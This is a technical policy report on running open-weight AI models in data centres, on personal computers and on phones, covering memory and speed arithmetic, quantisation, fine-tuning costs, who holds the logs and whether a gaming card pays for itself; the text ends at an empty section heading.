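# Open-weight AI models in data centres, on personal computers and on phones: who can run them, and what policy can reach

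## What are open-weight models, and what are the three deployment tiers?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI all publish such models. Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading them, holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. What people can do with a download depends largely on their hardware. Some models fill a data-centre server, some run on a gaming computer, and some fit on a phone. A government that wants to prevent a harmful use needs somebody it can reach, and who that is depends on whose machine runs the model.

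A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that make it up. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses a long series of multiplications to combine the tokens so far with its parameters and calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, developers adjust the parameters over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, without changing the parameters. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, while inference takes the file of parameters, a program that can read it and enough memory to hold it.

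A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host. People who use Claude or GPT-5 send text through an account or a programming interface (API) and get text back, without receiving the model's parameters. The developer of an open-weight model releases the parameters but usually keeps the training data, training code and method private, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. A fully open-source project publishes those too. AI Central gives the example of OLMo, from the research institute AI2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and code.

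Few releases meet the best-known definition of open source, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the information about training data that the definition requires. Many people still call open-weight models "open source". The weights are enough for a company to run and alter a model, but not to find out what the developer trained it on, check that material for bias or copyrighted text, or reproduce the result.

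### Three tiers of hardware

This report sorts open-weight models into the three tiers below by the minimum hardware they need to run acceptably. These are working categories that no law defines, and the boundaries between them are imprecise.

Models in the cloud-scale tier need one or more servers, each with several data-centre accelerators, the processors that do most of AI's arithmetic. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the file at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes after quantisation to 4 bits, which saves space by storing each parameter less precisely. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters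 for any one token. That reduces the arithmetic, but a server normally still has to hold the whole model in memory.

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training its earlier Kimi K3 further, and the two are the same size, so reports on K3's hardware needs are a fair guide. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators and needs at least sixteen of the smaller B200s. For serving many users at once, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 accelerators or more, according to Northflank, a company that sells hosting for such models.

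The consumer tier covers models that run on one gaming graphics card or one personal computer. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, which has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 55.56 GB, too much for a 32 GB graphics card, but a 4-bit version, *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, takes up only 19.54 GB. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his blog, ran a 17 GB version on his MacBook Pro and called 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably equipped laptop. The model received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise the site has recorded.

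Edge-tier models run inside a phone, car, robot or appliance with a few gigabytes to spare. Qwen 3.5 4B has four billion parameters, which take up about 2 GB at 4 bits each. In *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects mentions a discussion of whether it already beats the original ChatGPT model, and thinks it arguably does. Not every edge model is a chatbot. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the model runs on the phone.

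Models with the same brand name can belong to different tiers. The Qwen3.8 generation also includes a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which needs 397 GB of storage even at one bit per parameter, according to Runpod, a company that rents out graphics cards.

Computers with large shared memory make the boundary between the consumer and cloud-scale tiers less clear. The graphics card in an ordinary gaming PC has its own, rather small memory, but in some newer machines the main and graphics processors share up to 128 GB. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, more than thirty such laptops were due in autumn 2026, and they can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes running a model with 125 billion parameters, compressed to 72.5 GB, on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine.

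Some hobbyists run models too large to fit in their computer's memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parts for each token, so software can leave the rest on disk and fetch them as needed. Willison (2026) relays one user's report of running Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, this way on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. The report is a social media post, not a measurement, and reading from disk is far slower than reading from memory. Still, it is a reason to treat the tiers as describing where a model runs at a useful speed, rather than where it can run at all.

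Renting hardware also blurs the tiers. The hosting company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator that is not on the official list of supported hardware, for $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. These figures come from a single run reported by Hyperstack, which sells this service. Even so, a person who owns no suitable hardware can evidently operate a cloud-scale model for an afternoon. Small models run in data centres too. For example, Runpod offers Qwen3.8-27B on a single rented consumer card.

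### Where a model could run and where it does run

A model's tier is the smallest type of machine that can practically run it. People often confuse this with where a given copy is running, but a model that runs on a phone can also run in a data centre. Many people who use a cloud-scale open-weight model never run the weights themselves. Lambert observes that demand for subscriptions from Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai is very high even though both companies publish their models, and he expects most people to choose the cheap ready-made interface.

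Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open-weight within two weeks. Moonshot offered it through its own app and API in October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Until the weights were released, customers were in the same position as customers of a closed model. Afterwards, nothing changed for customers who kept using the app, because their prompts still went to Moonshot and Moonshot could still close their accounts.

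The four ways to run an open-weight model differ in who holds the logs (the record of prompts and answers) and who can shut the model off.

| Way of running | Who operates the model | Who holds the logs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a host | The host, sometimes the developer itself | The host | The host, by blocking an account or dropping the model |
| On rented servers | The customer | The customer, on the cloud company's machines | The customer, or the cloud company by ending the rental |
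| On owned servers | The organisation that owns them | That organisation | That organisation |
| On a personal device | The user | The user, if the software keeps any | The user |

Third parties can obtain the logs that a host keeps. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. The Atlantic Council notes that OpenAI could comply because the conversations were stored on its servers. ChatGPT is a closed service, but a host that stores its customers' conversations with an open-weight model could face the same kind of order.

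Users have fewer options when a provider withdraws a closed model than when it withdraws an open-weight one. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in 2026, AI Central reports, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. A host can drop an open-weight model just as abruptly, but its customers can move the same parameters to another host or run them on their own machines, because a published file is very hard to recall.

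On rented servers, the customer installs the model and decides what to record. The cloud company knows who is paying, which machines they rent and how heavily those machines are used, but it does not ordinarily read the prompts. It can cut a customer off, but it may have little idea when it should.

When people run an open model on their own hardware, no outside party automatically sees how they use it. The Atlantic Council's statement that such models "do not send anything anywhere" is true of the parameter file, but the application running the model can still upload whatever data its maker chooses. Privacy therefore depends on the application as well as the model.

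Some safeguards are run by the host and are not included in the weights. Mistral, the French developer, claims that its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests. The Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) says Mistral also warns that its API's protections do not apply to copies hosted by others. Anyone who moves from the API to a private server keeps the refusals trained into the model but loses the API's filters.

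Licences mainly affect hosts. Under Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot can find a business of that size but has no comparable way to find one person with a copy.

### Release and access

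The gap between having a file and being able to use it is the subject of a framework that Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put forward. Release, in their terms, is the developer's decision to make a component such as the weights, code or training data available. Access is whether people have what they need to use that component, and it has three axes:

- Resourcing is the hardware and money that hosting, inference and adaptation take.
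- Technical usability covers the interface, the API, the licence, the skill a user needs and the possibility of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behaviour.
- Utility is what the system offers once it runs, such as the languages it handles, whether it accepts images and how long a text it can take in.

Most of these variables affect both legitimate users and attackers. A simple chat window helps people who cannot program, including both experts and attackers. High running costs shut out poorer researchers and may also deter some people with bad intentions.

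Solaiman and colleagues then compared four leading language models as of early 2025: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, both open-weight, and the closed GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running Llama locally at 8 bits took at least eight H100s at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 not counting the servers. At 16 bits and with the longest input the model accepts, it took twelve, or $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200s, about $256,000. Few people would pay that, and the alternative was an API, as with the closed models. A million output tokens through an API cost $1.10 from DeepSeek, $15 from Claude, $16 from Llama and $30 from GPT-4, so Llama was slightly more expensive to use than Claude. All four models had a chat interface, an API, some means of fine-tuning and a customised licence. Only the closed models accepted images, and DeepSeek v3 had the longest list of supported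 languages.

On these measures, whether a model was open-weight was a poor guide to how easy it would be to use. That finding is sound for the models compared, but it would be a mistake to generalise it, because both open-weight models were cloud-scale, where publishing the weights changes least for an individual. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek's reasoning model that runs on a personal computer, which removes the $200,000 barrier. Renting also lowers that barrier for large models, since buying the 32 accelerators in Hyperstack's run would cost $800,000 at $25,000 each. The "yes" for fine-tuning also covers two different situations, because the developer of a closed model can refuse or stop a fine-tuning job on its servers, while nobody can do so on a machine the user owns. Prices have also changed, and in late 2026 Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 listed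 at $4.40 per million output tokens and the closed Claude Fable 5 at $50.

### Sorting by purpose instead

Lambert instead divides models by purpose. He expects three classes, two of them open. Closed frontier models will do the most demanding knowledge work and coding. Open frontier models are large and compete with closed ones on the same general abilities, and though they are weaker, they are good enough for many uses. He thinks small open models are the neglected opportunity. They should do narrow, repetitive jobs ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper, often as tools that a closed model calls. He wants developers to build models that excel at one to three tasks and to stop using general tests to advertise small models.

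His classes do not line up with the hardware tiers. Under open frontier models, he discusses OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as one that can work locally, so that class spans both personal computers and data centres. A small model that sorts invoices for a closed agent would belong to his third class even if it ran only in a data centre, though it could fit on a phone. A model's purpose better predicts who will pay for it and whether anyone will keep building it. But who can keep a copy and run it unobserved depends on the hardware, since a model built for invoices is as easy to copy onto a laptop as one built for conversation.

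## What decides which hardware can run a model?

To run a model at a useful speed, a machine needs enough memory to hold the parameters and must be able to read them quickly. The processor's arithmetic speed also matters, but it is rarely the limit when only one person is using the model. Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates of memory and speed, which explain most of the differences between the tiers.

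### Memory for the parameters

There are eight bits in a byte, so the parameters need:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually published models at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte. The table applies the rule to models of four sizes.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest suitable machine at 4 bits |
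|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A phone |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | A PC with a 32 GB gaming card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A computer with 128 GB of shared memory |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | A server with several of the largest accelerators, or more than one server |

At 16 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB, twice the memory of the largest gaming card. It would need a data-centre accelerator such as the 80 GB H100, or a computer with 128 GB of shared memory. At 4 bits, it fits on the gaming card with 16 GB to spare. Quantisation makes an even clearer difference to a model with 120 billion parameters, moving it from the cloud-scale tier to the consumer tier. The 16-bit version would fill three H100s and leave no room for anything else, so it needs a server with at least four, while the 4-bit version fits on a laptop. A model with 2.8 trillion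 parameters stays in the cloud-scale tier because it would need eighteen H100s even at 4 bits.

Quantised files are usually larger than the rule predicts. The rule gives 13.5 GB for Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, but the version described earlier takes up about 6 GB more. Quantised files contain extra numbers for decoding the compressed weights, and their makers often leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, puts one common "4-bit" format at about 4.5 bits per weight. ESIIL's *Where LLMs Live*, a guide from an environmental data science centre in Colorado, suggests allowing 40 to 50 GB for a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters, for which the rule gives 35 GB.

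### Memory for the conversation

A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, at each of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation). This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with the conversation:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens so far × bytes per value

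The 2 is there because the software stores both a key and a value. Heads are units within a layer that compare tokens in parallel, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores per token.

Meta's Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128 (Singh 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*). With two bytes per value, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB, to the key-value cache. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 1 GB of cache. One of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, needs almost 17 GB, four times as much as the model's weights at 4 bits. A phone could hold this model and a short chat, but not a conversation that long.

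The size of the cache depends more on a model's design than on its parameter count. Llama-2-13B, an older model, needs 0.82 MB per token, while the much larger Llama-3-70B needs 0.33 MB because groups of its attention heads share keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that 128,000 tokens would take 336 GB in Llama-3-70B without this sharing and about 42 GB with it. DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values further, to 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3-70B. Software can also quantise the cache itself, though Singh warns that with simple methods quality falls faster below 4 bits.

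Manufacturers' claims about what fits can differ because the cache and the operating system also need memory. NVIDIA said its DGX Spark desktop, which has 128 GB of shared memory, could handle models of up to 200 billion parameters at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. The weights of a model that size take 100 GB, which leaves 28 GB for everything else. The figure of 120 billion parameters given earlier for laptops with the same amount of memory leaves more room.

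A host needs a separate cache for each active conversation. Serving Llama-3-70B to a hundred customers at once, each with 128,000 tokens of text, would take 4.2 TB of memory for the caches but only 140 GB for the model at 16 bits. So the smallest machine that can run a model for one person may be far too small to offer it as a service.

### Speed

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which keeps the processor busy. But it writes an answer one token at a time, and the processor has to read the weights from memory again for each token, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

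Singh's figures for the H100 show how unequal the two demands are. Writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. At 16 bits that is one operation for every byte the chip reads, but an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. With a single user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. This gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

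Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second. In an ordinary "dense" model all the weights are active, so the processor reads the whole model for every token.

NVIDIA's largest gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, according to *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* (Bendle, 2026). A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 16 GB, so the card's bandwidth limits it to 1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second.

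The laptop and phone figures below are estimates because they assume a number of data lines between the processor and memory. RTX Spark is NVIDIA's new laptop chip with shared memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Spark devices are now officially on sale* lists a Lenovo model with LPDDR5X-9400 memory, in which each data line carries 9.4 billion bits per second. With 256 lines, as in the related DGX Spark, the bandwidth would be about 300 GB per second. A phone with the same type of memory and 64 lines would reach about 75 GB per second.

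| Machine | Bandwidth | Dense model at 4 bits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | about 75 GB/s (estimate) | 4 billion parameters, 2 GB | 38 tokens/s |
| RTX Spark laptop | about 300 GB/s (estimate) | 32 billion parameters, 16 GB | 19 tokens/s |
| RTX Spark laptop with 128 GB | about 300 GB/s (estimate) | 120 billion parameters, 60 GB | 5 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,792 GB/s | 32 billion parameters, 16 GB | 112 tokens/s |

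Five tokens per second is about as fast as most people read, so it might be tolerable for a short chat. But many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At five tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than half an hour.

Actual speeds are usually lower than the limit, partly because the processor also has to read the cache for every token. With the cache included, the limit for Llama-3-8B at 4 bits on an RTX 5090 falls from about 448 tokens per second at the start of a conversation to about 86 once the cache holds 128,000 tokens. Some software can exceed these limits by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass.

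Hosts can read the weights once and use them for many customers at the same time. Singh calculates that an H100 running a model at 16 bits would need about 295 simultaneous short conversations before arithmetic, rather than reading the weights, limited its speed. A chip in a data centre can therefore produce far more text than the same chip would for a single owner, which helps hosts charge low prices.

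### Mixture-of-experts models and slower memory

Many layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Speed therefore depends mostly on the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, while the memory required depends on the total number of parameters.

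NVIDIA promotes one such model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB, for its new laptops. IT-Online's *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (2026) gives its size as 74 billion parameters, and by the usual naming convention "A9B" means nine billion are active. At 4 bits per weight, it would need 37 GB of memory but read only about 4.5 GB per token. A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second could then generate at most about 67 tokens per second, compared with about eight for a dense model of the same size. The "24GB" in the name seems to refer to the memory of the cheapest RTX Spark laptops. If so, NVIDIA must have compressed the weights to less than 2.6 bits each on average.

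Kimi K3.1 Pro works the same way on a larger scale. At 4 bits, it uses about 52 GB of its 1.4 TB for any one token. An owner cannot keep only those 52 GB, because the router selects experts again at each layer for every token, and the next token may need different ones.

If a model does not fit in the fastest memory, software can put part of it in the computer's main memory or on disk. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) notes that an accelerator can calculate directly with data in its own memory, but usually has to copy data in from main memory or a solid-state drive first. The connection that carries this data then sets the model's speed.

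At 16 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB, and only half of it fits on an RTX 5090. For each token, the card can read that half in about 18 milliseconds, but the other half has to cross a connection rated at about 64 GB per second, which takes half a second. This limits the model to about two tokens per second, compared with 28 if the whole model fit on the card. Disks are slower still. With a drive that reads 10 GB per second, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about five seconds per token if none of the required experts were already in memory. A dense model of the same size would need more than two minutes per token.

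A machine also needs software that supports both its hardware and the model. Much of the software for personal computers depends on llama.cpp, an open-source program. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces its history through 7,681 accepted code changes. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. This worked because the speed of reading weights often matters more than the speed of arithmetic, and because a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fitted in most computers' memory. By March 2026 llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware. About 800 of the accepted changes were for NVIDIA's hardware, nearly twice as many as for Apple's. Contributors also have to add support for new model designs and tools to convert their files, so a computer with plenty of memory may not be able to run a new model on the day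 its developer publishes it.

### How much quality does quantisation cost?

Quantisation rounds the weights. In the simplest 4-bit format that Kurt describes, the software divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.034 becomes 3, which the software later reads as 0.03. Each block's scale takes 16 bits, or half a bit per weight, so the format uses 4.5 bits per weight in total. Each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between the available values and quadruples the average squared error.

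Models lose little accuracy at 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that four 8-bit methods stayed within 2.5% of the full-precision model's accuracy in most tests. Results at 4 bits varied more, depending on the method and the task.

Good 4-bit methods preserve most of a model's ability. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and called 4-bit weights nearly lossless. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only 1.36 percentage points. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% at 16 bits and 80.0% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version needed only about 6.5 GB and was smaller, faster and more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. So for a given amount of memory, a larger model with fewer bits may be the better choice. That result comes from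 one set of tasks, and the paper does not rule out losses in abilities it did not test.

The rounding method also affects quality, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ noticeably. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B lost substantial accuracy when each weight was simply rounded to the nearest 4-bit value. More careful methods run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors do the most damage.

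Quantisation harms small models more than large ones. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B lost less than four points on most reasoning tasks at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B lost much more on AIME25, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where a small early error can spoil many later steps. The paper also found that low-bit models tend to write longer answers, which cancels some of the gain in speed. Both results matter most for phones, because their owners depend on small models and have little choice but to quantise them.

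Losses grow quickly below 4 bits. Kurt compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on five tests, on which the 16-bit model averaged 69.5. The most compact 3-bit format cut the file from about 16 GB to 3.7 GB and the average score to 65.5. A 3-bit format that kept more detail took 4.3 GB and scored 68.8. The compact version's score fell from 77.6 to 68.3 on school mathematics problems but by less than a point on a test of everyday common sense. *Any-Rate* (2026) tested its own method on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The method retained 95% of the original accuracy at 3.5 bits but only 69% at 2 bits, though no other method in the comparison did better at 2 bits.

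Very large models may tolerate such compression better, which would help explain why people make one-bit versions of them. But these experiments cover models with tens of billions of parameters at most, so they are weak evidence about a one-bit version of a model with 2.4 trillion.

Researchers also know less about how quantisation affects work with long documents and languages other than English. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of quantised models on long inputs, some of which were as short as 8,000 tokens. It also cites evidence that reasoning suffers more when the text is in a non-Latin script.

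A safety test of the original model at 16 bits is probably a fair guide to what a good 4-bit copy can do on a gaming PC. It is more likely to overstate what a heavily compressed copy can do on a phone.

### Running a model and changing it

Fine-tuning takes much more hardware than inference. ESIIL says memory is mostly what limits inference, while computing power, storage speed and the connections between accelerators limit fine-tuning, because training passes through the data repeatedly.

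Fine-tuning every parameter also takes much more memory than inference, because the software has to store each parameter, the correction to apply to it and running averages of past corrections. The most common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times as much as inference at 4 bits. A 4-billion-parameter model that runs in 2 GB on a phone would need about 64 GB for this kind of training. A 32-billion-parameter model would need 512 GB, and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 45 TB, the combined memory of 560 H100s.

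Methods that need less memory leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, often called an adapter. One such method, QLoRA, keeps the original model at 4 bits per parameter during training. A 32-billion-parameter model would then take 16 GB, and training an adapter with 1% as many parameters would take about 5 GB more, which leaves some working space on a 32 GB gaming card. Adapters work well for changing a model's style, behaviour or skill at a particular task, but are less suited to teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

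A small fine-tuning job also takes a manageable amount of time. Training takes up to about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for inference. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A card that sustained 100 trillion operations per second would finish in a little over five hours.

The owner of a good gaming PC can run and change a consumer-tier model. A phone owner can run an edge-tier model but will normally need another machine to change it. Changing a cloud-scale model takes an owned or rented data centre, even with an adapter, because the original model still has to fit in memory.

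Not everyone who can run a model can fine-tune it, but fine-tuning produces a file that its maker can publish like any other model. Once one person with the right hardware has published a fine-tuned version, everybody who could run the original can run that version too. The cost of fine-tuning therefore limits how many people can make their own versions, but does little to limit how many can use them.

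### What the hardware costs

Hardware for running models at home became much more expensive in 2026. NVIDIA's official price for the RTX 5090 graphics card is $1,999, and the research group Epoch AI once used the card, at "under $2500", as its example of what an individual could buy for this purpose. In mid-November 2026 the cheapest one in stock at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599.99, according to Infobae's *Una de las tarjetas gráficas más caras de Nvidia vuelve* (2026). In October most had cost more than $9,300. NVIDIA denied a rumour that it had discontinued the card but admitted that supply was somewhat limited.

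A shortage of memory chips is a major cause of rising graphics card prices. The price of computer memory rose by 500% in twelve months as manufacturers diverted supplies to AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Some AI companies also buy gaming cards for their own servers, so they compete with people who want to run models at home. Cheaper cards have since become more expensive too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), a survey of the lowest prices in ten countries, found that graphics card prices had risen by 35% in three months.

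RTX Spark laptops went on sale on 16 October 2026, starting at $2,599 with 24 GB of memory. GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* (2026) attributes the high starting price to the memory shortage. An ASUS model costs $4,499.99 with 64 GB and $6,999.99 with 128 GB, while HP's 128 GB laptops start at $5,109, according to Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop went on sale a year earlier with 128 GB for $3,999.

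At these prices, a laptop with 128 GB of memory can cost less than an RTX 5090 alone. The HP laptop costs about $40 per gigabyte of memory, and the card about $206. The card is still better for speed, with about six times the laptop's estimated bandwidth. The laptop suits people who want to run the largest possible model, especially a mixture-of-experts one, and the card suits those who want quick answers from a smaller model. The shortage has made it expensive for newcomers to run consumer-tier models, but people who already own a suitable computer can keep downloading new models.

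## What do users gain and give up at each tier?

People who run a model on their own machine gain privacy, the freedom to change the model and a copy that no company can take away. But they usually get a weaker model and have to maintain it themselves, and buying a new gaming graphics card to run it is unlikely to save them money. The table compares four common arrangements. Cloud-scale models appear twice because paying a host for access is very different from operating such a model.

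| | Cloud-scale model through a host | Cloud-scale model on owned or rented servers | Consumer-tier model on a personal computer | Edge-tier model on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best open-weight models | The best open-weight models | Enough for much routine work | Short chats and narrow tasks |
| Cost | A charge per token | Tens of dollars an hour to rent, hundreds of thousands to buy | About $2,600 to $8,000 for a new machine, plus electricity | Nothing beyond the phone and its charging |
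| Privacy | The host receives every prompt | The operator holds any logs | Prompts stay on the computer unless an application uploads them | Prompts stay on the phone unless an app uploads them |
| Delay | Short, unless the servers are overloaded | Depends on how many people share the servers | No queue, but cheaper cards read long prompts slowly | No queue, but slow writing |
| Works offline | No | Only on owned servers with a local network | Yes | Yes |
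| Freedom to modify | Whatever the host allows | Complete, within the licence | Small add-ons on a good gaming card | Normally needs another machine |
| Upkeep | The host's job | Needs specialist staff | The owner's job | The app maker's job, or the owner's |
| Dependence | The host can close an account or drop the model | A cloud company can end a rental | Needs outside software and hardware for new models | Also needs the phone maker's and app maker's support |

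Confidentiality is a common reason to run a model locally. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) is a guide for small and medium-sized firms that hesitate to send sensitive data to an outside company, partly because of privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. Other people need a model that works offline, like the farmers who use their phones to check cassava leaves for disease.

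Some firms also want to adapt a model. Knoop and Holtmann ran one 8-billion-parameter model with three adapters, for customer support, technical writing and structured data. Switching adapters at random between requests caused little slowdown, so one gaming card can serve several departments. The model's licence still applies. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, mentions terms that limit commercial use or forbid firms to train a competing model on the output.

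How much a weaker model matters depends on the work. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dhruv Amin, whose company sells an app-building tool, says most work by AI agents isn't hard. Dheeraj Pandey of the software company DevRev says open-weight models are almost as accurate as the leading closed ones on his firm's tests of office tasks. Both men sell products that cheaper models make more profitable, and Pandey's comparison includes open-weight models too large for a PC.

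### Does a gaming card pay for itself?

Suppose a buyer pays $6,600 for an RTX 5090, about the lowest price in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Suppose also that the card generates 100 tokens per second, close to its upper limit of 112 for a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and that a host charges $0.30 per million output tokens for the same model.

The card takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to generate a million tokens. Knoop and Holtmann measured a power draw of 309 to 390 watts on a busy RTX 5090. At 350 watts, a million tokens take 0.97 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.12 at the American business rate of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. The owner saves about $0.18 per million tokens.

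tokens needed = card price ÷ (host's price per token − electricity per token)

This comes to about 36 billion tokens. The card would have to generate text nonstop for more than eleven years to produce that many. Somebody who generates a million tokens a day, about eight long novels, would need 99 years, so in practice they would never recover the price. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

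| Change to the example | Saving per million tokens | Tokens needed | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.18 | 36 billion | 11 years |
| Host charges $0.60 | $0.48 | 14 billion | 4 years |
| Host charges $0.15 | $0.03 | 198 billion | 63 years |
| Electricity costs $0.27 per kWh, the EU business average | $0.04 | 176 billion | 56 years |
| Electricity costs $0.40 per kWh, as in Germany and Italy | None | Never recovered | Never recovered |
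| Card costs $2,000, its original price | $0.18 | 11 billion | 3.5 years |

The example leaves out some things that favour the card. Hosts also charge for the tokens in a prompt, which a card processes much faster than it generates new ones, and the owner can play games on the card or sell it later. But the rest of the computer also uses electricity, and a buyer without a suitable computer must spend more. TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000* gives $7,999 as the lowest price for a whole PC with this card.

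Prices may be starting to fall. According to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), the cheapest cards in Germany cost €7,176 on 30 November, down 17% to 19% from their highs of the previous two weeks. People who already own the card for gaming can ignore its price. In the United States they save money from the first token, but at German electricity rates they would pay more for power than the host charges.

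Knoop and Holtmann got a more favourable result because they assumed a busy office. They compared a $2,000 RTX 5090 with GPT-5 nano, a cheap closed model that they consider about as capable as the smaller models they tested. The card would pay for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but would take about 24 years at one million.

If the card costs $6,600, it pays for itself in about two years and eight months rather than 292 days. Cheaper cards pay for themselves sooner. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti took 73 days in the original calculation, which priced it at $500. It now costs a little over $750, according to UNIAN's *Техноблогер назвав найвигідніші та найбільш переоцінені відеокарти 2026 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report on card prices. At that price, it would take about 110 days. So a firm can save money if many employees share a cheap card and a small model is good enough for them.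 The calculation assumes short prompts. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, electricity alone cost about $0.14 per million tokens on an RTX 5090, more than half the price of GPT-5 nano.

### Why hosts are cheaper

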